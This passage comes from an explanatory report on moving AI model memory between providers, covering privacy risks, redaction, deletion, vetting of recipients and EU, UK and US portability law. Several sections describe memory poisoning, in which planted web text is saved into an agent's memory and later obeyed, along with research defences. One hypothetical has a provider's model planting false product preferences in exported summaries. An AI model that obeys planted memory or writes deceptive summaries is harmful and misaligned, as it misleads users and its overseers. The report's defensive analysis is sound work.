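The incentive to stay open could also weaken. Riley expects that these expensive services will eventually have to earn a return, and the companies best placed to build detailed profiles gain the most from keeping them. Moure and colleagues say the key challenge is getting the market incentives right. They would consider penalties for companies that lock in users' data if independent memory services aren't widely adopted.

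Standards bodies may not produce a common format soon. The Data Transfer Initiative notes that the IETF has produced few personal data formats since those for email, calendars and contacts, partly because participants argue at length over details such as the name of a field. The Initiative expects most new formats to come from informal arrangements, and it considers trust between companies a bigger barrier than formats.

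A small company might let users export the profiles it infers about them, hoping to attract people who worry about being locked in. But that wouldn't help anyone leave ChatGPT unless OpenAI did the same.

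## What privacy and security risks come with moving memory?

Tools that make memory easier to move also make it easier for the wrong person to read or tamper with. Some of this risk exists without a move, because the assistant already holds the information. But a move creates new copies, puts them under another company's terms, and can carry mistakes and planted instructions along with the facts.

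### A whole history in one file

When the translator downloads her ChatGPT history, she copies two years of conversations from a password-protected account to a folder on her laptop. Anyone who can open the laptop can read and copy them, and she may never find out. Dash and colleagues found health information in about a third of participants' saved memories, and full chats contain far more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, gives examples of prompts people type, such as how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. An abusive partner who found that last prompt in an export would learn that the person who typed it was planning to leave. Tech and Social Cohesion warns that in a conflict zone, a readable record on a phone could endanger the phone's owner at a checkpoint.

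Someone holding a user's unlocked phone could ask ChatGPT what it knows about her, so refusing to export anything wouldn't remove the risk of exposure. An export adds a lasting copy outside the account, which she can't protect by changing her password.

The EFF argues that the US government should need a warrant to get chat logs. A warrant requirement would limit what officials can demand from a company, but it wouldn't help a user if a militia searched their phone. Users can encrypt the exported file and delete it after the import. A direct transfer between companies would avoid putting a file on the user's device. Zhao and Zhao let an agent's export refer to passwords without containing them, so someone who steals a copy of the agent's memory doesn't get the passwords to its owner's accounts.

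### Choosing what to take

Users can also reduce the risk by transferring less data. Tech and Social Cohesion describes Selective Memory, an open-source tool the CDT built for this purpose. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses keywords and patterns to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, and the tool produces an edited file for the new assistant. It runs entirely on the user's device, so no additional company sees the chats.

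Simple rules are predictable, but they miss whatever their designers didn't anticipate. A rule might catch the word "diagnosis" and miss "the results came back and I can't stop crying". In places like Goma or Aleppo, the dangerous facts may be someone's ethnicity, religion or presence at a protest. The code is open, so local groups could add rules for these facts.

The tool also requires users to install Python, a programming language, and review conversations one at a time. That is manageable with 75 conversations, the median in Zaman and Hoque's audit, but the translator has hundreds. The CDT describes the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. Those companies could build the same choices into their own export and import pages.

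Even carefully redacted text can reveal sensitive information. Yang and Iqbal give the example of a 35-year-old in Mountain View, recently diagnosed with depression, who wants a therapist nearby. Removing the age and town leaves the diagnosis, and removing the word "depression" still leaves the request for a therapist. When they removed identifying details from users' queries, a profiling program could still assign each query an average of 1.93 labels from a standard list of advertising categories. A two-year history would give the program many more queries to analyze.

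Yang and Iqbal added plausible decoys beside the true details, which protected privacy 45.3% better than removing details or making them vaguer. This works for a single question, because software on the user's device can filter the decoys' effects out of the answer. In an imported history, though, the new assistant might save the decoys as facts.

Redaction can also make memory much less useful. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, a review of 180 sources, discuss a test called MemJoin. It uses invented cases in which an assistant can reveal something private by combining separate records. For example, one note might give the address of a weekly appointment, and another might mention which clinic is there. These are the results for one memory system:

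| What the assistant could see | Cases in which it revealed the private fact | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Records with sensitive values masked | 0% | 5.2% |
| Records without the clues that linked them | 5.6% | 19.2% |

Masking stopped the leaks but left the assistant unable to complete about three quarters of the tasks it could otherwise do. Removing the linking clues prevented more than half of the leaks and hardly affected completion, although the assistant refused requests about twice as often. The assistant did poorly even when it could see all the information, so the exact figures may not apply to better systems. Still, a tool that checks each conversation separately would miss links of this kind.

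### Other people's secrets

The translator's history also contains details of her clients' contracts, her daughter's school and perhaps a friend's divorce. She can agree to move her own information, but these people haven't agreed to have theirs moved. The GDPR says an export must not harm others' rights, but this rule is hard to apply here because a company can't easily tell whose private information a chat contains.

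Assistants that see and hear will make these privacy risks worse. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) points out that smart glasses and always-on microphones also collect information about people other than the user, and it treats bystanders' privacy and consent as a central design requirement. A user who moves a year of such recordings could be giving the new provider the words of hundreds of people who never chose it.

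Removing names doesn't help much with close relatives, since "my daughter's school" identifies the child to anyone who knows the translator. Another approach is to record who was entitled to see each item. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which Lin and colleagues review, Liu labels each memory with its original audience. If the system writes a summary from two conversations with different audiences, it shows the summary only to people in both audiences, or withholds it. Liu tested this on controlled histories. It would not protect anyone if the new company ignored the labels.

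A simpler option is for the translator to leave the contracts behind and take only her list of 300 terms, which reveals very little about any client.

### New uses and new terms

Facts can also turn up in the wrong context. The translator mentioned the school run so that ChatGPT could plan her day. A new assistant drafting an email to a client might explain that she can't talk at three because she is collecting her daughter. Whether a fact should be shared depends on who receives it and for what purpose, and a summary may keep the fact without recording whom she meant it for or why she shared it.

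One safeguard is a separate program that selects the information each task needs. In *AirGapAgent* (2024), by Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, one trusted model sees the user's information and passes only the relevant part to a second model, which deals with outsiders. Lin and colleagues report a 97% protection rate for this design when outsiders tried to manipulate the assistant into revealing more, though the test used artificial profiles and single exchanges. An assistant's choices can also reveal information. If it never offers clients a call at three, a regular client may guess that the user has a standing commitment then.

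Everything a user imports also comes under the new provider's terms on training and advertising. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five providers in March 2026. One personalizes ads by default and, if memory is on, uses past chats and stored memories to choose them. All five promise in some form not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers the promises genuine. But providers share data with contractors, sometimes for purposes like safety audits, and users usually can't find out who may see their conversations.

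*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot privacy policies, emphasizes how much data companies can collect through default settings and warns about companies keeping it indefinitely. Users who move should check the new provider's training and advertising settings before importing anything, because changing them later won't undo any training. That provider may also run into financial trouble. In November 2026, the chat logs of 20 million Character.AI users entered a bankruptcy sale, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AI Weekly*.

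### The copy left behind

After the move, the old provider still has its copy until the user deletes it, and deletion may be slow or incomplete. OpenAI's help pages indicate that a memory summary can remain for another 30 days after the user deletes the chat it came from (Rojas, 2026, *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*). Yang and Iqbal note that providers may also keep deleted data for human review, for safety checks or because the law requires it. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that storing conversations as embeddings can bury personal information deep in a system, where it is hard to delete. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues point out that users cannot prove that a provider has deleted anything.

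Deleting the original record isn't enough to erase a fact. In AfterDeleteBench, which used 200 pairs of artificial profiles, researchers could still reconstruct a deleted fact from other stored items 73.5% of the time. They could no longer recover it once they also deleted or rebuilt everything the system had derived from it.

But this works only if the system has recorded which items came from which. In an experiment, Lin and colleagues removed half of those records and tried to trace the items derived from a fact. They missed 36.9% of those items when the removed records were scattered and 79.0% when the removed records formed one continuous stretch.

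Thorough deletion can also destroy memories the user wants to keep. Lin and colleagues compared three ways of removing a fact from an agent's memory, with 24 trials of each:

| Method | Trials in which the deleted fact remained | Trials in which an unrelated fact survived |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only the original record | 1 | 16 |
| Delete everything linked to it | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuild the memory without it | 0 | 22 |

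The second method emptied these small memories because every item was linked to every other. Rebuilding worked best, and users can do that when they change providers. If the translator redacts her history before the new assistant builds its memory from it, the assistant never receives the facts she removed. The old provider still has her original data, so she also has to delete her chats and saved memories there, close the account, and trust the company to complete the deletion.

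### Mistakes and planted instructions

Some imported memories will be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery recommendation for a friend who loves sponge cake. A memory system that infers too much might record that the user is no longer allergic. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and both it and California's privacy law give people a right to correct errors. California's law explicitly covers conclusions that a company draws to profile someone. But such an error is harder to spot after a move, because the new assistant may receive only the conclusion, without the bakery conversation it came from.

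Other people can also plant false memories deliberately, an attack security researchers call memory poisoning. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security risks, defines it as lasting corruption of an agent's memory that influences its later decisions.

Agents read web pages and documents written by strangers, which may contain text that resembles an instruction from the user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) traces this vulnerability to the way agents write their memories. When an agent condenses a long session, it doesn't separate what the user wrote from what a stranger wrote. Weeks later, it may follow the resulting note as if the user had asked for it.

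*AgentCanary* (2026) tested whether agents could recognize harmful content in their memory while doing ordinary tasks. Most of the models remained vulnerable, apparently because they trusted whatever they retrieved from memory without rechecking it. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026) followed poisoned content through several memory systems over many sessions. A single poisoned item could change an agent's behavior in later sessions, but the systems differed greatly in how often they retrieved it, how far it spread and how much it affected the agent. The paper leaves systematic testing of defenses to future work.

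Because of these differences, a planted note that did nothing in the old assistant could influence the new one. The note may also seem more trustworthy after the move, since the user pasted it in herself.

The old provider could also abuse an import. For example, it could train its model to add a false preference for its partners' products to every departing user's summary, and the next assistant would then recommend those products to the user. This case is hypothetical, but it would require no hacking, because the old model already writes the summary.

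A user can catch some of this by reading a summary before pasting it. Instructions to the assistant deserve more suspicion than descriptions of the user. Users won't read hundreds of old chats that closely, so the new company should treat imported text as information, never as commands, and show the user what it proposes to remember.

### Where did this memory come from?

A digital signature, like the one Inflection promised for Pi's exports, can show that nobody has altered a memory. But as *MutMem-V2* (2026) cautions, an unaltered memory can still be false. Suppose the translator's agent reads a web page that falsely claims a client has a new bank account. The agent saves the claim and signs it like any other note, so the false memory has a valid signature.

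*MemLineage* (2026) therefore adds a record of each memory's sources. It has four security goals:

1. Every entry comes from a known author.
2. A note based on an outside source can't pass as trusted just because the agent rewrote it.
3. These labels survive when the memory is stored, moved and retrieved.
4. An agent can't use an untrusted note to justify a sensitive action, such as a payment.

Signatures alone met only the first goal. With the record of sources, the system met all four, and the checks took less than a millisecond per operation. In the bank account example, the agent could still remember what the web page claimed but couldn't send money based on that claim.

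*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a fuller record, which would link each memory to the user's original request, the tool that supplied the information and the permission to save it. Anyone who discovered that an attacker had interfered with a session could then isolate all of that session's memories and keep the rest. Zhao and Zhao's system also checks a memory's recorded history when an agent moves to a new computer.

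*MutMem* (2026) lists signatures, source records and transferable memory among the features of earlier systems. But the summary that users paste into Claude or Gemini is ordinary text with no signature or record of its sources. Even if the companies added these, the old provider would create them itself, so they couldn't expose a provider that lied about where a memory came from.

### Keeping memory from the company that stores it

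Encryption alone doesn't hide everything from a company that stores someone's memory. Even if the company can't read a record, it may see that the assistant opens it before every medical appointment and guess what the record concerns.

Opal, which Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues proposed in 2026, hides these patterns. It uses oblivious RAM, which reads and rearranges stored data so that an observer can't tell which record the assistant retrieved. The search and the language model run inside protected hardware that the storage company can't inspect. This could make a user-held memory store much safer, because the user wouldn't have to trust whoever runs the computers.

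Lin and colleagues identify several gaps in this protection. The storage company can still see what type of operation is taking place. Opal's guarantee doesn't cover attacks that extract information from the hardware indirectly, or control what an assistant reveals when it contacts a booking service. A summary can also remain after the record it came from has expired.

Lin and colleagues' review covers transfers between "carriers", its title's term for forms of storage such as memory, prompts, model weights and learned skills, not companies. Most of its direct evidence about persistent memory comes from controlled experiments with artificial histories. One exception is HomeLLaMA, a system that kept household profiles on local devices and was tried by ten people over 25 days. Lin and colleagues looked for a study that followed one private fact through a booking, later learning and finally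 deletion, but found none. Applying these results to a move from ChatGPT to Claude therefore involves a good deal of guesswork.

### Who decides which companies can receive the data?

Direct transfers between companies would mean users don't have to handle the readable file, but they also make it easier to send data to someone dishonest. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Talking about Trust* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary service, Sid's Photo Sharing Garage. Sid offers people 10,000 Robux, the currency of the game Roblox, to transfer all their photos to him with one click. If he misuses the photos, the users suffer, and the company that sent the photos may face legal trouble and a damaged reputation.

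Large platforms therefore vet companies before sending them data. Their reviews differ, so a small company may have to pass a separate one for every platform. The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) has a registry of vetted recipients that could replace some of this work. *Announcing DTI's Data Trust Registry* (2025) lists five things to examine: whether the companies are who they claim to be, where they operate, how they protect data, what they tell users, and whether the user authorized the transfer.

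The pilot aimed to register at least ten companies and have one platform use the results when granting access. It far exceeded the first goal and met the second, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot* (2026). The organization also wants to apply the registry to AI agents, because a service that receives a request from an agent needs to know whom the agent really represents.

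The registry covers only direct transfers, but today's assistants mostly rely on pasted text and uploaded files, which nobody vets. Many people don't wait for vetted channels. The Data Transfer Initiative worries about users who give OpenClaw, an open-source agent, their account passwords and access to their local files.

Vetting protects users, but it also gives established companies a respectable reason to turn rivals away. Suppose a company has to decide on 100 applicants, one of which would misuse the data. If it approves them all, it shares the blame for the bad one and loses customers to the other 99, but it can avoid both by rejecting everyone. Even an honest company would lean toward refusing, and a dominant one would have a stronger incentive to refuse because it has more customers to lose.

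In an earlier report, the Data Transfer Initiative asked how to establish trust without undermining the user's request or the benefits of competition. Tech Policy Press' *Building Trust for Data Portability Within the DMA Framework* describes vetting as what most slows direct transfers from the largest platforms in Europe. The law that requires those transfers doesn't specify how companies should establish trust.

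An independent vetting body with published criteria would reduce the conflict of interest, much as regulators' accreditation of companies does in open banking. The Data Transfer Initiative's principles similarly call for "reasonable, well-documented" checks on both parties to a transfer, and reject unduly restrictive terms for access to data. But the registry isn't fully independent of the companies whose rivals it vets. Google is helping to shape it, according to a Google engineer in the Initiative's announcement, and platforms can still make their own decisions about access.

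Rules for vetting the assistants that receive memory would need a deadline for decisions, written reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal. Without these, a user whose chosen assistant fails the review would have to download her history and upload it herself, which would leave a readable file on her laptop.

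## Which laws could require AI memory to be portable?

No law clearly requires an AI company to hand over everything its assistant remembers about a user. The portability right in European data protection law covers the user's conversations but not the conclusions a company draws from them. The EU's Digital Markets Act has much stronger portability rules, but they don't yet seem to apply to any standalone AI assistant. Legislators wrote the other laws that might apply with cloud computing, household services or social media in mind.

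Suppose the translator lived in Berlin instead of Toronto, and ChatGPT held three items about her:

- a transcript in which she says she can't take calls at three because she collects her daughter from school
- a saved memory that ChatGPT wrote from that chat: "User is unavailable at 3 p.m."
- an inferred trait, "User is anxious about losing clients", which she never said

The table shows what each law would let her take, assuming she lived where it applies.

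| Law | Transcript | Saved memory | Inferred trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to portability | Yes | Unclear | No |
| GDPR right of access | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only as a copy sent to her |
| Digital Markets Act, if it applied to ChatGPT | Yes, with continuous updates | Yes if she asked for it, otherwise unclear | No |
| EU Data Act, if it applied to ChatGPT | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| UK smart data powers | Up to ministers | Up to ministers | Up to ministers |
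| California's privacy law | Yes | Yes, though perhaps not in a portable format | Yes, though perhaps not in a portable format |
| Utah's Digital Choice Act | No | No | No |

### The gap in European data protection law

Regulators read Article 20 of the GDPR as covering data that a person provided or a service observed, but not inferences. The translator's messages clearly qualify. It is less clear whether ChatGPT's replies do, because she didn't write them, but OpenAI includes them in its export anyway.

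The saved memory is harder to classify. A court could treat it as data she provided, because it repeats what she said in fewer words, or as data the company derived, because ChatGPT composed it. The European Commission and the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection regulators, address a similar problem in their draft guidelines on the Digital Markets Act (2025). The guidelines cover data created at the user's request, such as a playlist she saved, but not data the company creates from what she provided or did.

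Hardly any of the saved memories in Dash and colleagues' audit would meet a test based on whether the user asked for them to be saved, but about three quarters would meet one based on whether they state or paraphrase something the user said.

If she has the transcript, though, a new assistant can use it to write its own note about three o'clock. Losing the saved memory matters more if she has deleted the chat or if ChatGPT built the memory from dozens of conversations.

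The inferred trait falls outside Article 20, but she can still get it through the GDPR's right of access. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of all the personal data a company holds about them, wherever it came from. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "personal data" broadly, and in 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A note that a named user is anxious should count too.

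The right of access is weaker in other ways. The company must supply the data in a commonly used electronic form, but it doesn't have to structure the data for another program or send it to a competitor. It may also withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people. These limits matter less for an AI assistant, which can read ordinary prose, than for a music service, which needs labeled data. The translator could request the trait, wait up to a month, and paste it into Claude. She might prefer not to transfer it, but the request would still show her that it existed.

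These arguments all apply general rules to AI memory. In August 2025, Moure and colleagues were still asking regulators to confirm that AI memory qualifies for portability, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the question since.

### Continuous access, but only from gatekeepers

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers. A gatekeeper has a significant impact on the market and provides a "core platform service" through which businesses reach users (Bendinelli, 2025, *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*). The law's list of core platform services includes search engines, social networks, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

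Article 6(9) of the DMA goes well beyond Article 20 of the GDPR. If Article 6(9) applied to ChatGPT, the translator could have every new conversation sent to Claude automatically and without charge for as long as she kept her ChatGPT account. Under the draft guidelines, she could choose which kinds of data to send and from which dates, so she might send only last year's work chats. OpenAI would have to document its data and keep the menus neutral. It could remind her that the transfer was still running, but no more than once every three months.

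The draft also deals with other people's information. Article 20 covers only data about the person making the request, whereas the DMA covers everything she provided or generated, including what she wrote about her clients. The gatekeeper must let her exclude this material and must warn her that she is responsible for how she uses it.

A gatekeeper would also have few grounds for turning rivals away. It could ask a company requesting the data who it was and whether the data would leave Europe, but not what it planned to do with the data or whether it had suffered security breaches. These limits remove a convenient excuse for refusing competitors, along with a check that might protect users from careless ones.

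Moure and colleagues write that the DMA includes provisions for inferred data. Under the draft guidelines, however, Article 6(9) does not cover inferred data, so OpenAI would not have to transfer its inference that the translator is anxious. The European Commission (2026) expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of 2026, and the details could still change.

### Is ChatGPT a virtual assistant?

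The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (April 2026) lists seven gatekeepers and 23 designated services. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. Google, Meta and Microsoft are, but for services such as search, WhatsApp and Windows. According to the Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, the regulation already covers AI that is an integral part of a designated service. That probably includes AI answers inside Google Search but not the separate Gemini app.

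The simplest way to bring ChatGPT under the DMA would be to classify it as a virtual assistant. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, quotes the DMA's definition of one as software that processes requests and, based on them, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". The drafters had Alexa and Siri in mind. Hausfeld thinks chatbots may or may not fit, depending on whether the definition requires them to provide other services. An agent that sends email and makes purchases through a user's accounts seems to fit much better than a chatbot that only answers questions, so the legal argument for including ChatGPT has become stronger as its features have grown.

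ICLE, a law and economics research center, notes that scholars disagree about whether the Commission can stretch the existing categories this far or needs a new law. Another possible category is search. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. That designation brings duties such as risk assessments and audits, but not portability. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people use ChatGPT's search function. The DMA's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, along with tests of company size and business users. Even if the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the DMA, the portability right might cover only searches, which are a small part of what the assistant remembers.

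According to Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026), some groups told the Commission during the review that strictly enforcing the current rules would be enough. Others wanted it to add generative AI to the list of services, and a smaller number thought any regulation was premature. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, wants the Commission to designate the dominant assistants immediately.

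The European Commission decided not to change the Digital Markets Act. It promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, a category in which it had never designated a gatekeeper. On December 8, 2026, it designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as its first cloud computing gatekeepers (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said more AI and cloud investigations would follow (The News International, *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA*, 2026).

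The Commission opened the cloud cases in November 2025, decided them about 13 months later, and gave the companies another six months to comply. If it opened a similar investigation into assistants in January 2027 and followed the same schedule, users might get their new rights around August 2028. The Commission could move faster against a company that clearly met the numerical thresholds.

There is some evidence that the DMA's version of portability works better than Article 20's. About 40 outside developers, including Fabric, have connected to gatekeepers' systems to receive users' data. But this evidence comes from the Commission's assessment of its own law, and the Commission doesn't report how many people have moved their data. It also found that users and small businesses often didn't know about their new opportunities.

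### Laws for cloud customers and smart data

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers. A provider can require at most two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve her data, after which the provider must erase it. From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge for switching.

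The Data Act could make more of an AI's memory portable than any of the other laws. It lets a customer export a service's input and output data, including data her use of the service indirectly generated or helped generate. That seems to cover saved memories and could cover inferred traits too. But providers can withhold trade secrets, and OpenAI might argue that its profiles reveal how its memory system works.

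But it isn't clear that the Data Act covers consumer assistants. It applies to services that give customers network access to a shared pool of "configurable, scalable and elastic" computing resources. These services include some online software, and their customers can be individuals. A business that rents OpenAI's models through an API fits the description fairly well. But a person chatting on a free plan gets answers rather than configurable computing resources, so a court could easily decide that she isn't a cloud customer.

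Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers choose an industry and require its businesses to share customers' data with those customers or with companies they authorize. This approach, known as smart data, extends the open banking model to other industries. Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, reports that the government was looking at how to apply it to the digital sector.

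Ministers could therefore write rules for AI assistants without a new act of Parliament, and could explicitly include saved memories. Until they do, the act does nothing for ChatGPT users, though they still have rights of portability and access under Britain's version of the GDPR. Rights that depend on later regulations can be delayed for years, as happened with section 1033 in America.

### What American states have done

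The United States has no general federal privacy law, but many states have passed their own. Virginia's, for example, lets people get a portable copy of data they "previously provided" to a company. As with Article 20 of the GDPR, it is unclear whether saved memories count as data the user provided.

California's law goes further on inferences. Moure and colleagues point out that it treats a conclusion such as "likely to buy a car" as personal information that a company must disclose on request. The translator's anxiety would qualify if she lived there. But the company only has to use a machine-readable format for information "obtained from the consumer", so it might be able to show her the inference on a page that other software can't easily process. As with Europe's right of access, an AI assistant could probably read the page anyway.

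Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, sets out detailed portability duties for social media companies, starting in July 2026. It is meant to let people take their posts and connections to another network and stay in touch with those who remain on the old one. The act doesn't cover assistants like ChatGPT, because they have no network of friends to move. According to the Data Transfer Initiative, legislators have proposed similar laws in several other states.

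The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It compares them on matters such as age checks, disclosure, self-harm, advertising and the use of chats for training, but has no column for portability. An individual bill could still contain a portability clause, but portability is evidently not a priority for state legislators. The Data Transfer Initiative thinks chatbot and portability laws could eventually converge.

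### Covering whatever personalizes the assistant

The Data Transfer Initiative has proposed five principles for AI companies:

1. Users can download their personal data, or have it sent directly to another AI service, in a documented format that software can read.
2. The right covers personal data, including data that customizes the assistant, but not training data, model weights or other parts of the service that have nothing specific to do with the user.
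3. Transfer tools follow an open technical standard and work in both directions.
4. AI services connect to other services through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
5. Both companies in a direct transfer check each other's security, using reasonable and documented methods.

The second principle would settle the argument about saved memories because it depends on how the assistant uses the data, regardless of where the data came from. The translator could take both the note about three o'clock and the trait about anxiety if ChatGPT uses them to shape its answers.

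The user loses little if the weights are left out, unless the company has trained a personal adapter on her data. The exclusion mentions weights, but the adapter exists to customize the assistant for one person, so the principle as written could be read to include or exclude the adapter.

Moure and colleagues propose a similar rule covering data users supplied, data the service observed, and inferences that "materially shape the user experience". The rule would apply to the DMA's gatekeepers and every major AI company that controls users' memory, and would make access free for accredited developers.

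Neither proposal would necessarily cover an inference that a company uses only to sell advertising, since such an inference doesn't shape the assistant's answers. A user who distrusts the company may care most about that inference, and she would have to rely on the right of access to find it.

The Initiative takes no position on regulation. Riley, who runs it, hopes companies will adopt the principles voluntarily, making burdensome new laws unnecessary, but expects regulators to step in if companies start locking data up.

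### Is a built-in memory an illegal tie?

Moure and colleagues also suggest using competition law if independent memory services fail to catch on. Competition law can prohibit tying, which means using power over one product to make customers take another. In 2004, the European Commission found that Microsoft had broken the law by tying its media player to Windows. By analogy, OpenAI might be tying its memory store to ChatGPT if customers had to use that store and couldn't export its contents.

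A regulator would have to prove that OpenAI is dominant in the market for assistants, that memory is a separate product rather than just a feature, and that OpenAI forces its memory on customers. The existence of independent memory servers supports the view that memory is a separate product. Proving that customers are forced to take it could be the hardest part, because they can turn ChatGPT's memory off. Moure and colleagues could answer that this isn't a real choice if an outside memory store works much less well with ChatGPT than the built-in one.

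The DMA has its own rule against forced bundling, but it applies only between core platform services, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act*. The rule wouldn't help here unless the Commission first designated assistants. An ordinary competition case could take years.

Winning the case might not change much either. After the 2004 decision, Microsoft had to sell a version of Windows without the media player, and hardly anyone bought it. If regulators only made OpenAI accept outside memory stores, most users would probably keep the built-in one. A duty to export memory would do more for users who don't think about where their memory is stored until they want to leave.

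### Would a legal duty do more harm than good?

A law could freeze today's formats. A statute written around ChatGPT's original list of saved notes would already be out of date. Legislators can avoid this by specifying the result instead of the format. Under the draft DMA guidelines, for example, the recipient should be able to use the data immediately and effectively, and an AI importer may not need a fixed format. But vague duties can lead to mismatched systems, as happened with bank interfaces in the EU. A reasonable compromise would require companies to export everything, document the export, and give notice before changing it.

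A portability requirement could also be expensive for small companies. Suppose an export system costs $200,000 a year to run. A company with 100 million users pays a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $20. The DMA avoids this by applying only to gatekeepers, and the Commission says it imposes no compliance costs on anyone else. But people who use a small assistant could still be locked in. Extending the duty to all major AI companies, as Moure and colleagues suggest, would protect more users and still spare start-ups.

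Kirkwood reports that gatekeepers also told the Commission that making their services work with others would stifle innovation and raise security and privacy risks. Supporters replied that open standards are safer because outside experts can audit them. That is a fair answer about security, but it doesn't address innovation.

For AI memory, the innovation argument is that a company will invest less in understanding its users if they can take the results to a rival. Suppose a better memory system costs $5 per user to build and lets the company earn an extra $8 a year from each. The company makes money even if the user leaves after one year. If the system costs $10, the company needs the user to stay for a second year, so it might not build the system if switching is easier. Portability could prevent some worthwhile improvements, particularly expensive ones.

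The objection is weakest for transcripts, which users mostly write themselves, and strongest for inferred traits, which take the most work to produce. Excluding inferences, as the EU does, protects the company's incentive to produce them but leaves users with no right to take them to another provider. A narrower protection would require the company to release its conclusions but not the software that reached them. A rival could then read that the translator is anxious about losing clients, but would still have to build its own system to keep her profile up to date.

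Rivals could also benefit from the work without offering anything in return. The Initiative's third principle addresses this by making transfers reciprocal, so a company that accepts ChatGPT users' data would have to let its own users leave as easily. This is fair between large companies. But if OpenAI could refuse to send data to any company without a matching export tool, the translator's right to leave would depend on whether her new provider had built one. A safer rule would require each large company to offer both import and export, even if others don't.

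A company could free-ride more directly by training its model on replies from a competitor's model. Every exported ChatGPT chat contains the model's replies as well as the user's questions, and Google may already train on the chats people import. A law could limit the new company to using imported replies only to serve the person who imported them, unless that person agreed to more. Lawmakers would have to set that limit because the draft DMA guidelines stop gatekeepers from imposing conditions on how recipients use the data.

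Brcic (2025) argues in *The Memory Wars* that governments should require complete portability of AI memory within about a year, but warns that providers might leave a small country that did this alone. Brcic therefore proposes that small countries act together, as they do in the EU. An AI company would find it much harder to give up the whole of Europe than a single small market such as Croatia.

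## Would portable memory let users leave a misaligned provider?

Portable memory would help users leave a company they know is acting against them, but it would help much less against a model that misbehaves in ways they can't see. In early 2026 many Americans turned against an AI provider on principle, and the figures from those weeks give some idea of how much pressure departing users can apply.

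### The case for the freedom to leave

Riley argues that protecting people's rights over their data would align market forces with human interests, because people who can move freely will choose services that suit their needs and values, and companies will have to design for those. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser who wrote the chatbot guide for Tech and Social Cohesion, calls the freedom to leave "a safety feature". She points out that learning another chatbot is safer is of little use to someone who would lose everything her current one has stored about her.

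Letting users take their memory and leave is an attractive way to restrain AI companies because nobody has to agree first on what a well-behaved assistant is. A user can leave the same day, over something no rule covers, without proving anything, whereas a regulator has to write a rule and then prove that a company broke it. Safer companies gain the customers that careless ones lose, so caution helps a company grow. Companies that expect this may behave better before anyone leaves.

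The ability to switch providers already seems to help users on price. In Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says easy switching has forced AI companies to pass the gains from innovation on to users. ChatGPT's basic subscription has cost $20 a month for three years while the service has improved enormously. But misalignment is often much harder to see than a price or a new feature.

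### From noticing to leaving

Suppose 10% of a company's users notice a problem, half of those see a better option elsewhere, and 20% of those move. Then 1% of all users leave. If portable memory raises the share who move from 20% to 60%, 3% leave.

| Situation | Notice | See a better option | Move | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No portability | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Portability | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3% |
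| Good public ratings, no portability | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| Good public ratings and portability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 12% |
| Portability, but a well-hidden fault | 0.1% | 50% | 60% | 0.03% |

Portability helps only those users who have noticed the problem and see somewhere better to go. In the first case, that is 5% of users, so no more than 5% would leave even if moving took no effort. These percentages are invented, and in reality they would be linked, since people who follow AI news are more likely both to notice a problem and to know the alternatives. Even 3% can be a lot of people, since at a company with 900 million weekly users it is 27 million.

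The prospect of losing an assistant's memory of them doesn't yet seem to stop most paying customers from leaving, although the example assumes it does. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that the main AI providers keep only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) puts the rate at about 45% for OpenAI, 30% for Anthropic and just over 20% for Google. Some of the customers who stopped paying may have gone back to a free plan or given up on AI instead of switching. But when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who start paying it rises by about a quarter.

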